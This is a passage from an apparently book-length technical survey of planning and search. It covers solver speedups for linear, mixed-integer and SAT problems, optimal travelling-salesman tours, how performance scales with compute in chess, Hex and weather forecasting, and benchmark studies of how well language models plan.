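Interaction between subgoals can also make it impossible to finish one before starting the next. In a well-known blocks-world example, block C stands on A, while B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that first puts A on B has to move A off again to put B on C. One that first puts B on C buries A under both. The shortest plan puts C on the table, B on C and then A on B, so it starts on one subgoal, completes the other, and then returns to the first.

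Some methods coordinate the parts of a problem by putting a price on whatever they share. For example, an airline must give every flight a crew, and each crew's schedule must obey rules on rest and working hours. A program can build these schedules one at a time, using a price for each flight to favour schedules that cover flights still without a crew. It adjusts the prices as it goes. *Branch-and-price* combines this idea with search. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, calls it particularly effective for problems with the right structure.

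### How much solvers have improved

Many planning and scheduling problems can be written as a *linear program*, the problem of finding the numbers that minimise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. In a *mixed-integer* program, some of the numbers must be whole, such as the number of vans on a route. Linear programs are in P, but mixed-integer ones are NP-hard.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs use *branch and bound*, which combines relaxation with pruning. They first ignore the requirement for whole numbers. If the answer is to send 2.5 vans, they create one subproblem with at most two vans and another with at least three, and treat each the same way. No whole-number solution to a subproblem can cost less than its relaxed solution, so a solver can drop the subproblem if its relaxed solution costs more than the best whole-number solution found so far.

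In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms made linear programming about nine times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster. Separate tests showed that hardware had become about 20 times faster, which brings the total speedup to about 180 times for linear programming and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programming.

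These averages leave out the problems that only the new solvers could handle. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues reported the two results separately because a combined figure would be nearly arbitrary. The speed-up could be anything from 37 to 8,125 times, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

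Extra computing time helped much less. Running the old solvers for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more problems. Most algorithmic improvements reduce the number of subproblems rather than the time spent on each one. On one problem, an old solver needed 687,056 subproblems and a new one needed 915. Koch and colleagues also warn that developers have tuned recent solvers on these collections, which exaggerates the progress, and that each new idea now helps with fewer problems.

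*Satisfiability*, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting variables to true or false meets every constraint on a list. Planners can translate questions such as "is there a plan of at most 20 actions?" into this form. Modern SAT solvers rely on *clause learning*. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it, adds a constraint that rules out that combination, and jumps back to an earlier choice. This works well if a few choices cause each contradiction and the same combination would otherwise have come up many times.

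In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. They tested three solvers from each generation on 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The table gives the fewest and the most problems that a solver from each generation completed.

| Solvers | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1996–2003 | 37–73 | 71–93 |
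| From 2016–2019 | 77–106 | 188–195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one, and new software on the new computer did far better than either. The oldest solver, Grasp, completed 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. The result depends on a single collection of problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose partly because it was neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones.

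### The travelling salesman problem

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips through 20 stops. A method that stores the best route through every subset of stops reduces the work to roughly n²·2ⁿ steps, or 400 million for 20 stops. For 100 stops, it would take about 10³⁴ steps, which is still too many to compute.

Yet researchers have solved instances with tens of thousands of stops. In March 2025, a team at Roskilde University and the University of Waterloo finished computing the quickest walk through 81,998 bars in South Korea. The walk takes about 178 days, and no other order would cut the estimated walking time by even a second. This is the largest instance on a road map with a proven optimal solution. The largest of any kind has 85,900 points and comes from chip design, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. A program called Concorde solved it in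 2005 and 2006.

Finding a very good tour is much easier than proving that it is the best. Programs usually start with any tour, remove a few links, reconnect the pieces in a shorter way, and repeat until they find no improvement. To prove how good the result is, they relax the problem so that a tour can, say, use half of one link and half of another. They then add constraints that every real tour satisfies but the relaxed solution violates, which raises the lower limit on the length. Branch and bound closes any remaining gap between that limit and the length of the best tour found.

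The shortest known tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. That figure relies on a lower bound on the tour's length from 2007, and nobody has proved that the tour is optimal.

Proving that a solution is optimal can take a great deal of computation. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists a tour of 49,687 British pubs that took the equivalent of 250 years on one processor core, and a tour of 40,426 Japanese shops that took 43 years. The Waterloo team already had a solution for the Japanese tour that it knew was close to optimal, but needed another eight weeks to prove that the solution was optimal.

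Size alone does not determine how hard an instance is. In the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*, an instance with 33,708 places still has a gap of about 0.03% between the best tour found and the lower bound, although it is less than half the size of the Korean instance.

### Where structure runs out

SAT solvers can handle planning problems with millions of variables, yet random problems with several hundred can be out of reach. If each constraint involves three variables, the hardest random problems have about 4.3 constraints per variable. Solutions are plentiful when there are many fewer constraints, and contradictions appear quickly when there are many more. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that when a random problem has enough constraints to be unsolvable, proving so almost always takes exponentially many steps if the proof uses only the kind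 of reasoning behind clause learning. Faster computers or better heuristics cannot avoid this, though solvers with stronger forms of reasoning might.

Cryptographers remove exploitable structure on purpose. Changing one bit of the key in a good cipher changes about half the bits of the output, so a key with 127 correct bits out of 128 looks no better than a random guess. Some problems from other fields behave similarly. When Fichte and colleagues tried a modern solver on a collection from the early 1990s, it solved nearly every problem in less than a second but ran out of time on five large problems about *parity*, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity depends on every bit, so knowing all but one of them reveals nothing about the answer.

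Tightly coupled constraints can make even small problems hard. *Operational Research* singles out *market split* problems, in which a company divides its retailers between two divisions so that each gets a fixed share of the sales of every product. Moving one retailer changes the totals for all the products at once, so the problem can't be solved in separate parts. Relaxation doesn't help either. If each division should get half of the sales, giving it half of every retailer meets all the constraints but doesn't show how to assign whole retailers. The standard solvers of the late 1990s failed on problems with only a few dozen retailers and a handful of products.

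Delivery rounds show a milder form of the same difficulty. If several vans with limited space share the customers, adding a customer to one van's route may move another customer to a different van, which changes that van's route too. CVRPLib's *Best Known Solution Challenge* describes 100 such problems with 100 to 1,000 customers. Researchers have proved optimal solutions for only 61 of them, although they have proved optimal routes for a single van with more than 80,000 stops. Most of the best known solutions to the other 39 are probably optimal too.

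A haulage firm loses little without such a proof. But a solution that is nearly right is no use to a mathematician who needs to know that no solution exists, or to an engineer checking that no sequence of inputs can crash an aircraft's control software.

Sometimes people can change the problem instead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than human workers at finding their way around. The owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so the robots can always locate themselves.

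## How fast does performance rise with compute in games and engineering?

A solver either finishes a problem or runs out of time, but in many other fields extra compute makes the result somewhat better. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates the size of this improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration.

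### Five historical trends

For each field, Thompson and colleagues collected data on the performance and compute of past systems and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for |
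|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein structure | Match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019 and measure compute in positions per second. Ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the computer world championship after that. Compute grew by 38% a year. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add about 34 points a year, but the actual average was 37.6. Deep Blue's engineers had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase, to plan the hardware they needed to beat Kasparov.

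Thompson and colleagues calculated Go programs' ratings from the ranks of their human opponents and the handicaps in each game. Weather programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. The American weather agency NOAA cut the error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

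There is little evidence for the other two fields. Of about 200 papers from a regular contest in predicting protein structures, only five contained enough information to estimate compute. Oil companies use compute to map rock layers from the echoes of seismic waves. Thompson and colleagues had hoped to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

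They concluded that in all five fields, linear improvement required exponential growth in compute. That growth was affordable while computers kept getting cheaper. If prices stopped falling, each step of the same size would cost ten times as much as the one before.

### Separating compute from better methods

Programmers improved their methods while computers became faster, so a straight-line fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994.

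In the oil data, the effect of compute is hard to separate from the effect of time. According to the fit, ten times the compute adds 43 percentage points to BP's success rate, while each year subtracts 14 as the easy deposits run out. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so the two effects would come to roughly +228 and −294 points. Estimates this large that nearly cancel are fragile, because a modest error in one forces a matching error in the other.

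Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether performance jumped at the same times as compute. The gain from ten times the compute fell to 93 Elo points in chess, where the evidence was weak, and to 22 percentage points in oil. In Go it was still 209 points. For weather, only the three-day forecast showed a clear effect. The test may be too strict, because programmers often need time to make use of new hardware.

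Their main argument for causation is that practitioners in these fields run their own experiments. NOAA, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. These experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but the estimate of how much it helps still comes from the historical trend.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network by self-play and then changed only the number of searches per move. Over most of the range from 200 to 1,600 searches, each doubling added about 81 Elo points, or 269 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the historical figure for chess.

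For proteins, by contrast, the Rosetta@home project applied more compute to a fixed method, using volunteers' computers. Thompson and colleagues report the gain for the hardest proteins per tenfold rise in compute as 3% in their text but 0.3 points out of 100 in their table. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the historical trend.

### Learned forecasts and protein structures

The five protein results include those of DeepMind's neural networks AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. The median score in the contest's hardest category rose from just under 60 for AlphaFold 1 in 2018 to 87 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 was redesigned to produce the structure directly, so part of the historical slope comes from the redesign. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.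 AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules.

Weather forecasting changed in a similar way. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of past weather. It beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside the physics-based one in February 2025. The centre reported that the learned model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

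These systems moved much of the computation from each forecast to training, which took about four weeks on 32 chips for GraphCast. They also depend on older methods. GraphCast learned from a weather record reconstructed partly with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from a conventional estimate of the current weather. Still, someone who extrapolated the historical trend in 2017 would have badly overestimated the compute needed for a better forecast.

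### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board, so they can use it to study the effect of a problem's difficulty as well as the effect of compute.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the models during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. He set zero on the rating scale as the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

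He then took the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. On every board, this rating was flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. There were no sudden jumps, and the curves for small boards predicted those for larger ones.

Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. At a fixed amount of compute, in the range where more compute improved play, it also left the program about 430 points further below perfect play. Training a perfect 9×9 player took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 300 days on the same card, and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years. Complexity theory gives reason to expect this kind of growth, since deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.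 However, programs can beat people while playing far from perfectly, and they had surpassed human players on large boards by 2020.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the experiment with Connect Four and with Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of compute until they came close to perfect play, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute. The gain was the same in both games, although Connect Four has at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago has up to 288, so a larger branching factor evidently need not reduce the return to compute. Neumann and Gros could not explain why ratings rose so much faster in Hex, though they note that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width.

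Bigger networks can also play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in checkers and in Oware, an African seed-capturing game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. In both games the board empties as players capture pieces, so the same few endings come up often. The largest Oware networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging openings, which matter more. Neumann and Gros think the networks forgot what they had learned about openings as training went on.

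### Trading training for search

Jones also varied the amount of search per move, from 1 position to 512. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. For example, a program that used 450 units of compute per move could match its own strength with 30 units after ten times as much training, and with 2 units after a hundred times as much. Test-time compute can't be reduced any further this way once the search is down to a single position.

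As with any learned policy, the extra training reduces total compute only if the program plays enough. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play, then with ten times as much training, the compute saved during play equals the extra training compute after about 9.6 million moves.

Jones had expected test-time compute to improve play much more than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across every position that may come up.

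A small network may need far more search to play as well as a large one. Braun trained a second chess network with about a thirteenth as many weights as the first. The small network had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, and the large one had a rating of 2,925 with 1,000, although the margins of error overlap.

### Diminishing returns in which unit?

A constant Elo gain for every tenfold rise in compute means that the odds follow a power law, as in the earlier example of a 200-point gain. If the gain is s points, a player with k times its opponent's compute has odds of

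k^(s/400).

The exponent is 242/400 = 0.605 for the historical trend in chess and 500/400 = 1.25 for Hex.

| Compute relative to opponent | Chess: Elo lead | Chess: odds | Chess: expected score | Hex: Elo lead | Hex: odds | Hex: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 1.5 | 60% | 151 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4.0 | 80% | 500 | 18 | 95% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 | 94% | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

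A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore scores about 60% in chess and 70% in Hex. Hex has no draws, so the score there is also the chance of winning.

Whether returns diminish depends on how performance is measured. Within each game, every tenfold rise in compute adds the same number of Elo points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. If performance is measured by the odds of winning, returns diminish in chess, where the odds grow more slowly than compute, but increase in Hex, where ten times the compute improves the odds eighteenfold. Gains in expected score shrink in both games once one side wins nearly every time.

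Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the Elo ratings and found an exponent of only 0.05 for both chess and Go. This exponent means little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent but not the predicted result of any game.

In a toy model that Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggested that a Hex player might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though he allowed that the resemblance could be a coincidence. His fitted slope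 for Hex implies a 70% win rate with twice the compute, and the slopes for chess, Connect Four and Pentago imply about 60%, so the model is at best a rough guide.

In the toy model, the odds are n/m, which corresponds to 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that the same slope applies to any task with continuously varying scores if a system makes independent attempts and keeps the best. They compare language-model agents with this slope and find that the agents improved faster at first and more slowly later. Hex programs gained more from extra compute than they would have from repeated independent attempts. Chess programs gained less, partly because draws keep ratings closer together.

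Outside games, the natural unit of performance is often money or time. In the weather regressions, about 700 times the compute makes a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day forecast was before. That improvement may be worth the extra compute for a city in the path of a hurricane. Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million, so raising the success rate by one percentage point saves that much for every hundred wells. A logarithmic trend in drilling success cannot continue forever, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

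### Ceilings and draws

No amount of compute can improve on perfect play. The best Hex programs in Jones's experiment reached it, and the largest Connect Four networks that Neumann and Gros trained came within 10 Elo points of it. Nobody knows how strong a perfect chess player would be, but draws limit ratings well before play becomes perfect.

AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. If 90% of games between two engines end in a draw, an engine that never loses can lead by at most 35 points. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore often start games from unbalanced positions and let each engine play both sides, which produces more decisive games and can widen the rating gaps between the same programs.

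Braun measured the diminishing returns to search in a chess program with a fixed network. The program played versions of Stockfish 13 that could search only a limited number of positions per move, and the table shows the draws against the most evenly matched version.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Draws in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 18 |
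| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 56 |

The number of continuations grows exponentially with depth, so each tenfold rise in search adds roughly the same number of plies (moves by one side). The gain from each extra ply must therefore have shrunk too, falling by roughly two-thirds between the 469-point step and the 137-point step. The last two gains are too close to tell apart, given margins of error of about 50 points on each rating. The larger searches also examined several positions at once, which slightly weakens play.

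The improvement in Braun's program slowed well short of the limits of chess. The strongest setting of Stockfish 13 measured on the same scale is about 400 points higher, and Braun expects closing the gap would take changes in training, such as a much larger network or more search during self-play.

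## Can language models plan?

Researchers had learned a great deal about planning in theory, but in *(Automated) planning for tomorrow*, Geist (2017) warned that if its practical uses continued to stagnate, AI as a whole might suffer even while its other branches matured. He also thought that a breakthrough in planning, like the one in reinforcement learning, might realise both the promise and the peril of AI. Much of the progress since then has come from language models, which their developers did not build as planners.

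### Early failures

The first results were poor. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. In a related 2023 study, they reported that GPT-4, the best model they tried, found valid plans for only about 12% of problems on average. The problems were also small. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's blocks-world problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 actions or fewer.

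Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help, for example by suggesting plans for a conventional program to check. Later that year, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It solved nearly all of the group's ordinary blocks-world problems, but only about half of them when the group disguised the names of the actions.

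### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. A simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

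Shojaee and colleagues compared two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's, with and without long reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, reasoning used more tokens without improving results. It helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones both versions scored close to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more tokens at first, then fewer as their accuracy neared collapse, although they were usually well below their token limit. Including a step-by-step solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit.

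Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. One objection was that long answers may not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. But most models failed before nine discs, which take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write.

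When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. This is weak evidence of planning, because the program appears in many textbooks. The original test is also a weak test of planning, because anyone who knows the method can work out each move without comparing alternatives. A long list of moves mainly tests whether a model can follow a rule hundreds of times without a slip. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 5,110-token answer in 0.6% of attempts. With 99.99% accuracy per token, it will succeed in 60% of attempts.

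Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing these cases. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. It almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

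In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. In solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With the larger boat, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. That method doesn't work with the smaller boat, so the model has to find one of the few sequences that do.

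The models of early 2025 therefore had real difficulty following a rule for hundreds of steps and finding solutions to tightly constrained puzzles. Judging whether this was a fundamental limit required seeing what later models could do.

### Competing with conventional planners

Corrêa and colleagues published their study in 2025 and revised it in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest blocks-world problem had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 actions. Each model received the problems in PDDL, with worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program called VAL checked its plans. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes for each problem.

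GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234. The older planner LAMA solved 204. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain Gemini and Scorpion Maidu solved, and how many Gemini solved when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings.

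| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
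| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's narrow lead depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack and Spanner, the conventional planner would lead by 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the standard version of Spanner, the agent walks a one-way path to a gate, where it must tighten nuts with spanners that each work only once. LAMA solved only 15 of these problems, probably because its heuristics ignore negative effects, such as a spanner wearing out, so one spanner seems enough for every nut. A language model's plan only has to include picking up every spanner on the way.

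In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first. This simple method avoids nearly all search, but the model still has to track where the blocks are through a long series of moves. Tracking errors had ruined many Tower of Hanoi answers a year earlier. GPT-5 found a valid lift plan with 1,729 actions, more than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs.

### Names and familiar problems

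Random names make no difference to a conventional planner, but every frontier language model did worse with them. The number of solutions fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1.

In its written reasoning, Gemini also regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never identified the other four. However, it lost seven solutions in the domains it recognised and seven in the others, so recognition probably accounts for little of its success.

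A model with less room to reason may depend more on familiar names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) used blocks-world problems with shortest plans of at most 12 actions and limited the model's answers to 2,048 tokens. They renamed more and more of the terms that describe the state, without changing the problem. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% when all of these terms were renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

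Success on problems written in PDDL may not carry over to problems in other forms. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial relations such as order, enclosure and knots. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2% on the benchmark's planning tasks, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8%. On the easy level, Astra scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%.

### The cost of a plan

Language models can use far more computation than conventional planners. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. At roughly two operations per weight used, a 30,000-token answer takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A single processor core performing ten billion operations per second would need about two and a half days for that, whereas the conventional planners typically needed only seconds.

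Conventional planners need the problem written in PDDL, and this comparison leaves out that work. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models can also work from ordinary language and incomplete descriptions. A user with many similar problems can use the language model once for all of them, as Drexler and colleagues did when they had GPT-6 Astra write rules for a search program that takes little compute.

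### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the shortest plan is required, because no method that relies only on a language model can guarantee finding it.

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tests newer models on this harder task. The player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 board with one empty square until the tiles are in order. Some boards also had up to three blocked squares. Each model had to give its whole solution at once, without tools, and was asked for the shortest one.

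Each move brings at most one tile one step closer to its place, so a solution needs at least as many moves as the tiles' total distance from their places. Cheng and Ling used only boards with a solution of exactly that length. These boards are unusually easy for conventional search, since A* with this distance as its heuristic never has to explore a move that takes a tile further away. The table shows the results for five of the seven models, with extra moves averaged over the solutions that reached the goal.

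| Model | Reached the goal, 10–40 moves needed | Found a shortest solution | Extra moves | Reached the goal, 50–60 moves needed | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28 | 64.2% | 182 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 20 | 11.7% | 145 |

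The three best models never made an illegal move and always reached the goal, but their solutions were much less efficient on the longer puzzles. Astra averaged about 33 moves where 25 were enough, and about 126 where 55 were enough. The longer puzzles all had two or three blocked squares, which may explain part of the drop in efficiency.

Cheng and Ling also calculate an overall score by multiplying the share of solutions that are legal, the share of legal solutions that reach the goal, and the average ratio of the shortest possible length to the actual length. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466, compared with 0.830 for Astra. Unnecessarily long solutions lowered Sol's score the most, followed by legal solutions that didn't reach the goal, and then by illegal solutions, which were rare.

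### Judging what is reachable

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests which parts of planning are hard for language models, using 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true or what every successful plan must achieve along the way.

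Huang and colleagues then looked for the simplest statistical model that explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. It had two separate abilities and gave the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, p is 0.09, and raising the first factor to 1 would increase p only to 0.1.

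The ability to judge single actions improved greatly with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, but the ability to judge what is reachable barely changed with size and was slightly worse with longer reasoning. Judging reachability may be harder because of its computational complexity. A program can tell whether an action is possible by checking its preconditions against the current state, but to tell whether a fact can ever become true, it must determine whether a plan for it exists, which is PSPACE-complete.

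Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models in the study, was much better at using a list of reachable facts than at producing one. A complete list raised its accuracy on one kind of reachability question from 55% to 70%, while a partial list lowered it to 37%. When Huang and colleagues had the model write a program to work out the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the programs misrepresented the problem or searched it incorrectly. The final answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct.

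Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion weights, and they acknowledge that larger models may have abilities these lack. Almost every model scored close to zero on one kind of question, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

A model can sometimes find a valid plan without having to recognise dead ends. The usual method for the blocks world never leads to one, so a model that gets each step right will reach the goal. In Sokoban, a player has to recognise when a push would make the puzzle unsolvable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 puzzles.

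## What does extra computation buy language models on long problems?

When a language model fails at a problem, its user can run it again, let it reason for longer, or have it search through possible plans. Its developer can also train it further. All of these take more computation, but the benefit grows differently with each. On problems with many steps, the benefit depends heavily on whether the system can distinguish good intermediate results from bad ones.

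### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Researchers average this formula over all the problems in a benchmark to get *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This share rises more slowly than it would if every problem had the average p, because the problems still unsolved mostly have a very small p. For example, if the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts. If p were 0.5 for every problem, it would be only 0.2% after nine attempts.

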